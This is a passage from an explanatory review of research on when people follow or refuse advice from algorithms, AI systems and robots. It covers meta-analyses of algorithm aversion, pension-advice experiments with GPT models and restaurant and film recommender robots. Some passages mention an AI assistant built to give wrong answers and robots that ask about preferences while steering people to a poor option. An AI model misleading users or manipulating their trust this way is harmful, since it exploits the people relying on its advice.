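The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from transparency. Participants who saw the curves made slightly smaller errors, and Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. They also showed the curves only once and did not check whether anyone had studied them. Other kinds of explanation may work better than graphs. But the result counts against the idea that people refuse models mainly because they are opaque, since participants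 who saw the curves refused the model nearly as often as those who did not.

### Two decades of experiments

The broadest evidence for this view is *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of how consumers respond to AI. It combines 440 results from 76,142 participants and finds an average Cohen's *d* of −0.21.

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Here, a negative value means people responded less favourably to a machine than to a human. If people rated advisers on a seven-point scale and the standard deviation was 1.5, a *d* of −0.21 would put the machine's average about 0.3 points below the human's. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating of the machine would sit at the 42nd percentile of ratings of the human. Researchers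 conventionally call an effect of this size small, and it would be too small to notice by watching a few people.

Results also vary widely around the average. *Descriptive Statistics*, the team's published statistical output, gives −1.20 to 0.78 as the likely range for a new result. On those figures, roughly a third of the underlying effects would favour the machine. Some experiments find algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from a machine. *AI aversion or appreciation*, another meta-analysis, tries to explain when each reaction occurs.

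The size of the aversion depends on what researchers call the machine, what it does and when they ran the study.

| Group of results | Average *d* | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| **Name given to the machine** | | |
| Robot | −0.83 | 13 |
| Algorithm | −0.24 | 215 |
| Assistant | −0.22 | 98 |
| System | −0.17 | 102 |
| **Domain** | | |
| Transport | −0.80 | 7 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
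| Social welfare | −0.40 | 15 |
| Investing and finance | −0.26 | 60 |
| Healthcare | −0.19 | 55 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | −0.18 | 81 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |
| **Year of publication** | | |
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | 14 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | 29 |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | 97 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 300 |

The figure for robots, −0.83, is large. It would put the average rating of a robot at about the 20th percentile of ratings of a human. But it comes from only 13 of the 440 results, and about 90% of all the results came from studies that presented the machine in text alone. The meta-analysis therefore largely measures how people react to a description, which may differ from how they react to a robot in front of them.

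Esade, Valenzuela's university, links the dislike of robots to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at something almost human. The team's data offer little support for this explanation, because machines with human-like features had an average *d* of −0.07 and those without had −0.23. The uncanny valley would predict the opposite, though the difference could be due to chance.

The decline over time is better supported, because the most recent period has the most results. Since 2020, judgements of a machine's competence have shown no aversion (0.02), while feelings about machines (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) have remained slightly negative. According to Esade's article, resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. But the analysis only includes studies up to 2023, so few can have involved people used to chatbots, and none involved the systems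 of 2025 and 2026.

### Is it the machine or the comparison?

On average, people in these studies preferred a human expert, such as a doctor or a financial adviser, to a machine (*d* = −0.27), but they showed almost no preference between a machine and a person who was not an expert (*d* = 0.01).

Aversion was also stronger toward machines that decide more. The average *d* was −0.28 for machines with extensive autonomy and −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, for those with limited autonomy. This fits the experiments on adjustable forecasts very well. It also matters for recommenders, because a visitor who asks a robot where to eat can always go somewhere else. Most of the evidence for aversion concerns machines that have more control over the decision.

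Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it, and that it shrinks as experiments become more realistic. Their results only partly support this. Most features of a realistic study made no reliable difference individually. Results with real incentives averaged −0.16 and those without −0.22, while field studies showed slightly more aversion than laboratory or online ones (−0.25 against −0.21). Aversion varied most clearly with whether each participant judged both the human and the machine. When they did, the average was −0.38, twice the −0.19 found when different people judged each. Seeing the two side by side may prompt people to look for a difference, or to guess that the researcher expects one.

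### Why people might refuse

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1986 that people reject algorithms because they want perfection, and they know an algorithm must sometimes fail but believe a human could get everything right. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this by asking participants how likely each forecaster was to make a perfect prediction. Every group thought the model was more likely to do so than the human. In the larger airline experiment, even among people who thought the model was more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, seeing it err reduced the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%. Expecting perfection from humans therefore does not explain why people chose the human, though high expectations of a machine may make its errors more disappointing.

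Another explanation is that people think a machine can't see what is special about a case. Participants said humans were better at treating each student individually and at finding underappreciated candidates. In the larger airline experiment, however, they rated the model slightly better than humans at treating each state individually. Seeing the model err put people off in both tasks, so this belief can't be the whole cause. In the meta-analysis, machines presented as recognising people's uniqueness met somewhat less aversion (−0.13 against −0.24), but again the difference could be chance. The explanation is more plausible for a patient who thinks her symptoms are unusual than for a traveller choosing a route.

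A machine also cannot be answerable for its advice in the way a doctor can. If a doctor gives bad advice, the patient can demand an explanation and share the blame. If she follows a program, she may feel that she alone is responsible. Professionals have a similar worry, with some reason. In work by Shaffer and colleagues, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. The strong aversion in law, public safety and social welfare fits this account, but it fits others equally well, because mistakes in those fields are also serious and cases differ. Some researchers use responsibility to explain the opposite behaviour, arguing that people follow machines so that they can blame them. Since responsibility could explain both behaviours, testing it requires an experiment that varies who will take the blame, which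 the aversion studies described here did not do.

The wish for control has the best experimental support, because researchers varied how much control people had and saw their choices change. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that this wish may be connected with the belief that machines are rigid. Their participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and someone who expects a model to repeat its errors has good reason to want to be able to step in. That belief was correct for the fixed formulas in these experiments, but it is less obviously true of systems that developers keep retraining.

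### From disliking a machine to refusing its advice

Most studies of aversion record what people say about a machine they have read about. Only 67 of the 440 results in the meta-analysis (15%) measured behaviour. Their average effect was −0.14, which was not clearly different from zero or from the average of −0.23 for the other results. Anyone who concludes from the overall average of −0.21 that people will turn down a machine's recommendation is relying mostly on ratings.

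People's ratings of automated advice can understate or overstate their willingness to follow it. Most of the students with the deliberately wrong GPT-4.5 assistant sided with it, although as a group they rated it poorly. In the forecasting experiments, many people bet on the human even though they said they were equally confident in the model.

The difference may come from what each experiment asked people to do. The students could see the assistant's answer when they chose. The forecasters had to choose a method before seeing its predictions, and if they chose their own judgement, the model's forecasts had no influence on the result. The forecasting experiments are therefore good evidence about whether people will hand a job to a machine, but weaker evidence about whether they will follow a recommendation once they have heard it.

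Reluctance to use algorithms also exists outside the laboratory. In their follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2007 survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. They also cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms, in which those that used algorithms made smaller forecasting errors. The second survey does not show how much accuracy the other firms lost by not using algorithms, because better-run firms might be both more accurate and more likely to buy forecasting software.

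### What refusing costs

The cost is easier to estimate in the experiments, because the researchers could calculate what each participant would have earned with or without the model. In the first business-school experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 and people's own forecasts $1.38, so refusing the model cost about 22% of the money. In the larger airline experiment, the figures were 49 and 30 cents, a loss of about two-fifths. A hospital that refused a diagnostic program with a similar advantage would miss more diagnoses.

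These losses depend on the model being better than the person, which the researchers had ensured. People lose nothing by rejecting advice that is only a guess, as the robot's was in the drone experiments, and they can gain by overruling a machine when they have information it lacks. Fildes and colleagues found in 2009 that experts in supply-chain companies improved algorithmic forecasts when they made large adjustments, presumably because they had a definite reason, but not when they made small ones.

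Seeing a model's forecast first helps even the people who outperform it. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants predicted more accurately than the model, and all but one of those 68 had seen its predictions.

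## The view that people judge machine advice by competence and task

The forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied people who had seen no mistakes and found the opposite reaction. Participants gave estimates before and after seeing advice. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their estimates further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of songs' popularity and of whether people would find each other attractive.

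The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. Professionals who make forecasts regularly also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Results like these have led some researchers to conclude that people have no general leaning for or against machines. On this view, people judge automated advice by how well they think the machine does the task compared with themselves or another person, and by whether the task is appropriate for a machine. The same person may therefore follow a machine's advice in one experiment and reject it in the next. The professional forecasters fit this account, since they had more reason than lay people to trust their own forecasts.

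### Capability and personal treatment

The most developed version of this view is the Capability–Personalization Framework, which Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues proposed in *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025). They claim that people prefer a machine to a human only when the machine seems more capable than a human and the task seems not to need personal treatment. Otherwise, people prefer the human.

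MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports on research that found people tend to prefer a machine for forecasting a product's sales or identifying a painting's art period. They are reluctant to let one diagnose skin cancer or recommend films because they want to be treated as individuals, even though machines do these jobs at least as well as people. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personal treatment, but people still prefer a human for it because machines have not been shown to do it well. Presumably, a robot that recommends restaurants could also be very good at the job and still meet resistance from visitors who think their tastes are particular to them.

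Qin and colleagues tested the framework on more than 160 earlier studies that compared preferences for machines and humans, with over 80,000 participants in total. Coders rated how capable a machine would seem in each study's setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. The researchers sorted the results by these ratings. The table gives the average Cohen's *d* from three of their checks, and positive values mean people favoured the machine. In the first check, "high" and "low" mean above and below the median rating. The second leaves out eight extreme results, and the third leaves out studies that scored below the median on quality, based on criteria such as preregistration and attention checks.

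| Machine's capability | Need for personal treatment | Split at the median | Without extreme results | Better studies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

People favoured the machine only in the first row, as the framework predicts, and this held in all three checks. The preference is small. A *d* of 0.20 would put the average rating of the machine at the 58th percentile of ratings of the human, and a *d* of −0.70 at the 24th.

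These figures also help explain why Zehnle and colleagues found a slight aversion on average. In the median split, 292 of the 414 results come from the three kinds of task where people prefer a human. The average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers have studied. With these effect sizes, the average would be about zero if 71% of the results had come from the first row instead of 29%.

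Qin and colleagues also tested a popular alternative, that people accept machines for logical tasks and want humans for emotional ones. Thirteen coders rated 93 decision contexts from 1 to 6 for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each involved. Neither rating, alone or combined with the others, identified the tasks on which people reliably preferred the machine. The average *d* varied greatly with how capable the machines seemed but hardly at all with how emotional the tasks were. Where machines seemed capable, it was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones. Where they seemed less capable, the figures were −0.53 and −0.50.

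The framework's ratings may not reflect how people saw the machines or the tasks. Coders, rather than participants in the original studies, rated how capable the machines were. Some of those studies date from 2000, and a coder looking back may think a machine more or less capable than a participant did at the time. A single rating per task also cannot fit everyone when people in different positions see the task differently. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who regards ranking CVs as impersonal work that a machine does better, while the applicants regard it as very personal.

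Results also vary widely within each row. If the underlying effects in the first row follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of them would still favour the human. The strongest aversion appears where the machine seems less capable and the task needs no personal treatment. This is odd, because a person who simply added up the machine's two drawbacks would dislike it most when it had both. The result does not contradict the framework, which requires only that people prefer the human in that case.

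### What trust in robots depends on

Research on robots has reached a similar conclusion. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, collected 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, leaving out studies of software advisers with no robot. Ten of the studies provided 69 usable correlations, and eleven provided 47 usable experimental effects. The correlations between trust and all the factors studied averaged +0.26, and the experimental effects averaged a *d* of +0.71.

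Hancock and colleagues sorted the factors that affect trust in robots into those concerning the robot, the user and the setting. They divided the robot's factors into performance, such as how reliable it is and how often it raises false alarms, and other attributes, such as its personality, how near it stands and how human it looks.

| Factor | Correlation with trust | Experimental effect (*d*) |
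|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | +0.34 (5 studies) | +0.71 (2 studies) |
| Robot's other attributes | +0.03 (5 studies) | +0.47 (8 studies) |
| Setting | +0.11 (4 studies) | +0.47 (5 studies) |
| User | +0.09 (7 studies) | −0.02 (2 studies) |

Performance ranks first in both the correlations and the experiments. Its correlation of 0.34 with trust is modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation. Users' traits rank last in the experiments and correlate only weakly with trust. However, the experimental figure comes from just two studies, and Hancock and colleagues warn that the finding may reflect a lack of research.

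The robot's other attributes hardly correlate with trust, yet changing them in experiments affected trust as much as changing the setting did. One possible reason is that experimenters pick strong contrasts, such as a robot in the room versus a picture of one, while the robots in a correlational study may all be much alike.

Stories from soldiers illustrate how much performance matters. Hancock and colleagues describe a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. An armed robot called SWORD, which the US military sent to Iraq in 2007, was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe.

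A 2021 follow-up, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, added newer studies and confirmed that the robot, the user and the context all influence trust. According to the summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, robot factors still mattered more than user factors, but some user factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction, now had a significant effect. User factors had therefore become more important since 2011.

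*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extended the same approach to AI in general, with data from 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Reliability and anthropomorphism, the degree to which a machine seems human, both predicted trust. Several of the factors that predicted trust were unrelated to how well the AI performed, which is evidence against the view that people judge machines purely on competence.

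Almost all the studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust with a single questionnaire after an interaction. They therefore show what makes people rate a robot as trustworthy, which is not always what makes them follow it. Hancock and colleagues call for research that measures what people do as well as what they report.

People judge a robot by whether its advice matches what they can see, as well as by its record. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, young adults rated their trust in a robot that assessed threats. Trust was about 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 when visible signs of danger matched the robot's assessment, and about 2.5 when they did not. Whether the robot relied on physical evidence or on a psychological reading of people made no overall difference, which again suggests that the kind of task matters less than one might expect. Lower trust after a mismatch seems sensible, since a robot that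 contradicts plain evidence is more likely to be wrong. But these ratings suggest that people would trust a robot least when it notices something they cannot see, which is when it is most useful.

### Differences between users

Two people may respond differently to the same advice from the same machine because one is more inclined to trust machines in general. *More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in robots, distinguishes this general inclination from the trust a person forms in a particular system before using it and the trust that changes with use. A traveller who likes new gadgets might be inclined to trust an airport robot, trust it more after reading that it has won an award, and then lose trust when it sends her to a closed restaurant.

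Personality may also contribute. Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction*, note that researchers have identified it as a predictor of whether people accept robots, though accepting a robot differs from following its advice.

If people compare an adviser with themselves, their self-confidence should have more effect on whether they follow its advice. Experts have better grounds than most people for relying on their own judgment, but their expertise can also lead them to ignore advice that would have helped, as the professional forecasters did in Logg, Minson and Moore's research.

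### Advice about pensions

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far people followed an AI's advice and how they thought their own choice compared with it. For the experiment, they recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pension plans let them choose their own investments. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using information on past returns and risk. Participants then saw a recommended portfolio and could change their own. Their bonus depended on how their final portfolio did in a simulation.

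The researchers ran the experiment in spring 2024 and took the recommendations from two OpenAI models that were then among the best available. Given the same information about the products, GPT-4 Turbo recommended an aggressive portfolio with 30% in one very risky product, while GPT-4o recommended a cautious one with 5% in that product. The aggressive portfolio had an expected annual return 3.1 percentage points higher, but its returns were considerably more volatile. Each participant saw one of the two recommendations, chosen at random, and knew only that it came from an AI system.

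A portfolio is a list of eleven percentages, so the usual formula for the weight of advice does not apply directly. Choi and colleagues used a version of it for lists:

weight of advice = (change made · change advised) / (change advised · change advised)

Here "change made" is the final portfolio minus the first one, and "change advised" is the recommendation minus the first one. The dot means multiplying the two lists product by product and adding the results. With only one number to estimate, this reduces to the ordinary formula. A person who moved halfway to the recommendation would score 0.5, and changes unrelated to the advice would not count.

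Of the 400 participants, 323 changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. The average weight of advice among the 323 was 0.51. When the 77 who changed nothing are counted as zero, the average falls to 0.41, close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general. Participants thus gave the AI about as much weight as people usually give an adviser. The experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether participants would have given a person more weight.

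Randomly assigning people to see aggressive or cautious advice allows a firmer estimate of the advice's influence. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to the groups' final portfolios. The group that saw the aggressive advice ended up with more risk and a higher expected return, but the researchers detected no difference between the groups in expected return relative to risk.

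Participants who were more confident in their own choices followed the advice less. After the task, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% of the original portfolios did. Participants who mistakenly believed this closed about 14% of the gap between their first portfolio and the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios by about as much as other people did, but less of the change was in the recommended direction. The difference remained after Choi and colleagues controlled for financial literacy, attitudes to AI and several other traits, so knowing less about money does not seem to explain it alone.

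We would expect this if people weigh an adviser's competence against their own. But, as with the ratings in the drone and chatbot experiments, the researchers asked for the comparison only afterwards, so someone who had ignored the advice might have rated her own portfolio more highly to justify doing so. Bailey and colleagues found that people give more weight to advisers described as good. This is better evidence that an impression of competence comes first, because the description is information people are given about the adviser, not an opinion they report afterwards.

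### Judged competence is not actual competence

People who follow whichever adviser seems more competent may still often follow bad advice or refuse good advice. Let *a* and *p* again stand for how often the adviser and the person are right, and let *a*′ and *p*′ be what the person believes these figures to be. She will follow the adviser when *a*′ is greater than *p*′, but following makes her more likely to be right only when *a* is greater than *p*.

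The invented person from the earlier example gets 70 of 100 questions right, and her adviser gets 80 right. If she believes she would get 85 right herself, she will ignore the adviser and score 70, ten fewer than if she had followed it. If the makers then replace the adviser with one that gets only 55 right, but she has come to believe that it gets 80 right and she gets 70, she will follow it every time and score 55, which is 15 fewer than she would get alone. In both cases she follows whichever she thinks is better, and she scores lower because she is wrong about which one that is.

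The competence view is therefore compatible with much blind trust and algorithm aversion. Participants in the second drone experiment may have been judging by competence when they deferred to the machine, but its answers were guesses. In the pension experiment, about nine in ten of those who thought their portfolio beat the advice on both counts were wrong.

People's sense of whether they or the adviser is better may also have only a weak effect on how much weight they give advice. Choi and colleagues cite Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), who found that people combining their own forecast with an algorithm's hardly adjusted the weights to how informative each forecast was. The pension results suggest something similar. Participants whose first portfolio offered a worse return for its risk than the recommended one changed it somewhat more than others did, but they ended up no closer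 to the recommendation. Participants also followed the cautious and the aggressive advice about equally. Neither was plainly bad advice, so the experiment does not show whether participants would have noticed plainly bad advice.

The forecasting experiments also suggest that people care about more than competence, since many participants refused a model they had seen do better. Defenders of the view can reply that those participants thought the task needed personal treatment. This is plausible for predicting how an applicant will do at business school, but much less so for ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. If researchers can always explain a refusal afterwards by some judgement about the task, the view fits any result and so can't predict what people will do. To test the view fairly, researchers must measure or change what people believe about the machine and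 the task before showing them the advice.

People can be wrong about whether a task needs personal treatment, just as they can be wrong about a machine's competence. If a program diagnoses skin cancer as well as a doctor does, a patient who refuses it because she feels her case is special may not get a more accurate diagnosis. MIT Sloan suggests that organisations could try to reduce the feeling that a task needs personal treatment, and *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* offers its findings to designers who want to raise or lower trust as needed. Either approach could bring people's reliance closer to what a machine's competence justifies, but a company with a poor product could use the same methods to get people to follow its advice.

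## Whether a robot's body, manner and questions change what people choose

A company can make an automated adviser more persuasive without improving its advice by putting the software in a robot with arms and a face, giving it a warmer voice, or having it ask customers what they like before recommending anything. Most experiments on these changes use small decisions, such as where to eat, what to cook or which film to watch. Researchers can then have a robot and a screen give the same recommendation and compare how many people follow it.

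How much a robot's body, manner and questions appear to matter depends heavily on what a study measures. People may enjoy talking to a robot without trusting it, or say they trust it and then ignore its recommendation.

### A human, a robot and a kiosk

*Bon Appetit! Robot Persuasion for Food Recommendation* (Herse, Vitale and colleagues, 2018) compared how persuasive a human, a robot and an information kiosk were when recommending a restaurant. In this vignette experiment, participants responded to an imagined situation and didn't have to live with the result. The type of adviser made a difference only when the recommendation used one specific sentence. Herse and colleagues called the findings preliminary and suggested that human-like features may make an adviser more persuasive, to an extent that depends on the recommendation.

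If people were generally more willing to take advice from something human-like, the difference should have appeared with any sensible wording. Perhaps some sentences suit a person better than a machine. A kiosk could naturally say "this restaurant has four stars", but "I loved the fish there" would sound odd. The effect may also have been a fluke, since researchers who try several wordings have several chances to find a difference by luck.

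### Recommending a restaurant that was not the best

The same group's second experiment, *Do You Trust Me, Blindly?*, tested whether embodiment and preference elicitation affect trust in a restaurant recommender. Embodiment refers to whether the recommender has a physical body, a pictured body, or only a screen or text. Preference elicitation means asking users what they want before recommending, and tying the recommendation to their answers. Herse and colleagues measured trust by what participants decided and how credible they found the recommender.

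Earlier experiments of this kind had used simulated environments and systems that recommended the best option available. Herse and colleagues instead made the choice feel risky, so that participants had something to lose by following the advice, and had the system recommend an option that was not the best. According to the paper's abstract, the system's embodiment had no effect on trust, but asking participants about their preferences significantly increased it.

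The poor recommendation makes this a much better test of trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 diners would pick the best restaurant on a list without any help. If a robot recommends that restaurant and 70 choose it, the robot has changed only about 10 choices. Now suppose the robot recommends a mediocre restaurant that only 10 would have picked, and 40 choose it. The robot has then led about 30 people to a worse dinner than they could have had.

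Participants trusted the system more when it asked what they wanted, even though its recommendation was still not the best option. The extra trust was undeserved, so their trust became less well calibrated.

The participants' reaction was still understandable. An adviser who asks questions usually gives better advice than one who doesn't. A waiter who asks about allergies, for example, is less likely to make a customer ill. Questions may also ease the worry that a machine treats everyone alike, which Qin and colleagues think is a main reason people prefer humans for some tasks. But a robot can easily ask questions and ignore the answers. A restaurant chain could have one ask about spices and budget and then send everyone to the branch with the most empty tables. Herse and colleagues noted that their findings have implications for marketing and health promotion.

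A recommendation can fall short of the best option without being bad, however. A diner loses little by settling for the second-best restaurant, and doing so may be worth it to avoid comparing every menu in town. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a few friendly questions would get people to accept dangerous advice. It also found no effect from embodiment, but it may have missed a small one, and a different robot might have done better or worse.

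### Being asked or being given a reason

Preference elicitation in this experiment included both the user stating preferences and the system giving a reason for its recommendation. Because the two came together, the experiment can't show whether the user's involvement or the explanation raised trust.

Involving people in a recommendation may make them more willing to follow it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust it even slightly, and answering a robot's questions may give diners a similar sense of having a say. The case for explanation looks weaker, since graphs showing how a model predicted bicycle hire hardly affected whether people chose to use it. But those graphs explained the model in general, so the result may not apply to explanations based on what the user said, such as "you said you wanted somewhere quiet".

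To separate the effect of questions from that of an explanation, researchers would need to compare groups that get only questions, only an explanation, both, or neither. A later online experiment, reported in *Using Agent Features to Influence User Trust, Decision Making and Task Outcome*, tested a request for more information from the user as a separate feature.

A robot may earn more trust by acting on people's preferences than by only learning them. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) compared three strategies for a robot that worked with a person on a mission. One strategy learned the person's preferences and adapted to them, one learned them without adapting, and one did not learn them. After the mission, people rated their trust in the robot highest when it adapted to their preferences.

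That extra trust may well have been deserved, because a robot that acts on a person's preferences is more useful to them. In the restaurant experiment, the extra trust was undeserved because the recommendation was poor. A trust questionnaire would record the same improvement in both cases. The difference between deserved and undeserved trust will matter more as designers build preferences into robots. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (Huang, Doğan and Gunes, 2026) treats modelling users' preferences as part of designing social robots, and *Transformers Assisted Robotic Application for Personalised Diet Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that recommends food based on each user's profile.

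### Robots against phones and tablets

Two experiments from 2015 and 2016 compared film recommendations from a phone app with those from NAO, a small humanoid robot. Participants first rated ten films so the software could learn their tastes. It then picked six more for each person and divided them at random between the interfaces. The app showed a poster and a plot summary, while the robot read the same information aloud. A more expressive version of the robot also gestured, changed its eye colour and varied its pitch to suit the genre.

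In the first experiment, 18 Italians used all three interfaces in English. In the second, 30 people used the app and the expressive robot in Italian. People liked the expressive robot best, and 73% of those in the second experiment preferred it to the app. But they did not accept reliably more films from a robot than from the app in either experiment.

The experiments were small enough to miss a moderate difference. The first showed a hint of one among participants with good English, who accepted 9 of the 14 films the expressive robot recommended but only 3 of the 14 the app recommended. That comparison involves just seven people, though, and participants with weaker English showed no such pattern. The second experiment, in which everyone heard or read their own language, again showed no reliable difference overall.

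Another likely reason for the lack of an effect is that the recommendations were good. The software had learned what each person liked, and in the second experiment participants accepted more than 60% of its suggestions. When a film obviously suits someone, they have little need to rely on whoever recommended it. Also, participants only had to say they intended to watch a film for it to count as accepted.

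A robot made people less likely to accept advice in an experiment by Koçyiğit, Buzcu and colleagues, reported in *Effects of Communication Channels on Explainable Food Recommendation Systems*. They analysed data from 47 students and employees at a Turkish university. Each participant picked a profile, such as vegetarian or fast-food lover, and the system recommended matching recipes, with a reason for each. Participants could accept a recipe, ask for another or give up. Of the 47, 22 used only a tablet, and 25 used a tablet with QT, a humanoid robot that named each recipe, explained it aloud, gestured and made facial expressions.

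The acceptance rate was 95% with the tablet alone and 68% with the robot. Since a session ended when the participant accepted a recipe, these figures appear to mean that 21 of 22 people accepted a recipe with the tablet and 17 of 25 did with the robot. People who used only the tablet also gave more feedback on the recipes, averaging 14.72 responses compared with 6.52 with the robot.

The robot's body may not explain this result, because adding the robot also replaced tapping with talking, and the robot was slow and sometimes misheard people. Some participants lost patience, and some struggled with English. A quicker robot might have done as well as the tablet. Koçyiğit and colleagues also suggest that people may expect more from a machine with a body and so scrutinise it more.

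The group with the robot rated the recipes about as highly as the tablet group did, and gave the system a higher score for meeting their dietary needs (4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.41). That was the only statistically significant difference among 16 questions, and with so many questions one could easily arise by chance. Judging by the survey alone, the robot would have seemed to make no difference or help slightly, although fewer people took its recommendations.

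In 2022, Sakai and colleagues compared physical and virtual robots that talked with shopping mall visitors about food before recommending a dish. According to Koçyiğit and colleagues, people were more satisfied with the physical robots and agreed more with their recommendations, but their behaviour differed little. Some older experiments found that people took more advice from a physical robot than from a character on a screen. The evidence on whether people follow physical robots more is therefore mixed, though it is clearer that they enjoy them.

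### Robots in shops

Sales are a better measure of choice than stated intentions, because customers spend their own money. According to *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks* (2022), a recommending robot improved sales in a bakery, and a robot that a person controlled remotely sold toothbrushes. Robots' recommendations had more effect over time when they expressed confidence and included word of mouth, which fits the finding that the choice of adviser mattered when the recommendation was only one sentence long.

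A customer can buy a pastry from a robot without trusting it much, since the robot may only have got them to look at the shelf. Attracting more attention doesn't necessarily make a robot more persuasive, either. When researchers used robots of different sizes to advertise in a shopping mall, a bigger robot drew more notice, but smaller ones were more effective because people found them easier to interact with.

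In *Drivers of Social Robot's Recommendation Acceptance* (2025), people were less willing to accept a robot's recommendations in a fine-dining restaurant than in a café. This may be because people in an expensive restaurant are paying partly for a waiter's knowledge and attention, and because a wrong recommendation there costs more.

### Voice, gaze and a human appearance

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) combines research on social cues, which are robot features, such as a voice, a face or a gesture, that resemble those people use to read one another. Its meta-analysis of trust covers 44 results from 4,147 participants and includes chatbots and virtual characters as well as physical robots. The average correlation between more human-like or natural cues and trust was 0.17 without nine results that researchers had reported only as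 "not significant", and 0.14 with those results counted as zero.

These effects varied by cue but were small, accounting for 2% to 3% of the variation in trust. They correspond to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.3, which would put the average rating of a robot with the more natural cue at about the 62nd percentile of ratings of the other version.

| Cue | Example of a comparison | Correlation with trust | Number of results |
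|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Smooth or not smooth | 0.20 to 0.31 | 8 |
| Face and gaze | With or without eye gaze | 0.17 to 0.28 | 6 |
| Language | Warm or not warm | 0.22 | 7 |
| Voice | Human or synthetic | 0.13 | 8 |
| Appearance | Human-like or machine-like | 0.10 to 0.12 | 13 |

Looking human had the smallest effect. To explain this, Xu and colleagues suggest that some robots may have looked human enough to be unsettling, that people may now be used to human-like machines, and that a machine-like appearance can help if people associate machines with objectivity. In two studies of an ice-cream-serving robot, participants rated an industrial design above more human-like ones, even though serving ice cream is usually a person's job.

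How a voice sounds may matter more for trust than whether it is human. In the largest voice experiment, with 640 people, hearing a human voice instead of a synthetic one had a correlation of only 0.07 with trust. In an experiment with 110 people, hearing a smiling voice instead of a neutral one had a correlation of about 0.39 with trust, but one experiment is weak evidence. Xu and colleagues searched for papers published up to May 2020. Synthetic speech has become far more natural since these studies, so the effect of using a human voice is unlikely to have grown.

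One of the seven results behind the figure for language compares a Pepper robot that made no errors with one that did, which is a difference in competence rather than manner. Leaving it out lowers the average only slightly, from 0.22 to about 0.20. Designers should not expect charm to make up for mistakes. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports on a Drexel University experiment in which errors reduced people's trust and reliance whether or not the robot used social gestures.

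In their meta-analysis, Xu and colleagues also found that social cues, such as a smile or a gesture, tended to affect trust more when the robot was in the same place as the person. Having a body, physical or pictured, made no such difference. This is compatible with the restaurant experiment, where embodiment did not affect trust. The meta-analysis does not show that people trust a robot more because it is in the room. It also compares separate studies, which may have differed in other ways.

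Xu and colleagues counted only what people said about a robot. They left out five papers that measured trust through behaviour, such as how participants divided resources. Their averages therefore don't show how many more people would follow a robot that smiled.

Some experiments on gaze measured behaviour. In one described by Xu and colleagues, a robot with eye gaze was better than one without at making people feel moral pressure and getting them to donate voluntarily. In other work on persuasive robots, gaze mattered more than gestures, which helped only when combined with gaze. People may give money because a robot seems to be watching them, without believing that it knows anything.

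### Following a robot when unsure

People who don't know the answer have another reason to follow a robot, since it might be right. In Holbrook and colleagues' online drone experiment, people in this position deferred to a talking humanoid about as often as to a text box. All the machines appeared on a screen, so the experiment did not test physical presence, but it suggests that looking and sounding human adds little when people are uncertain about a fact and think the machine is good at the task.

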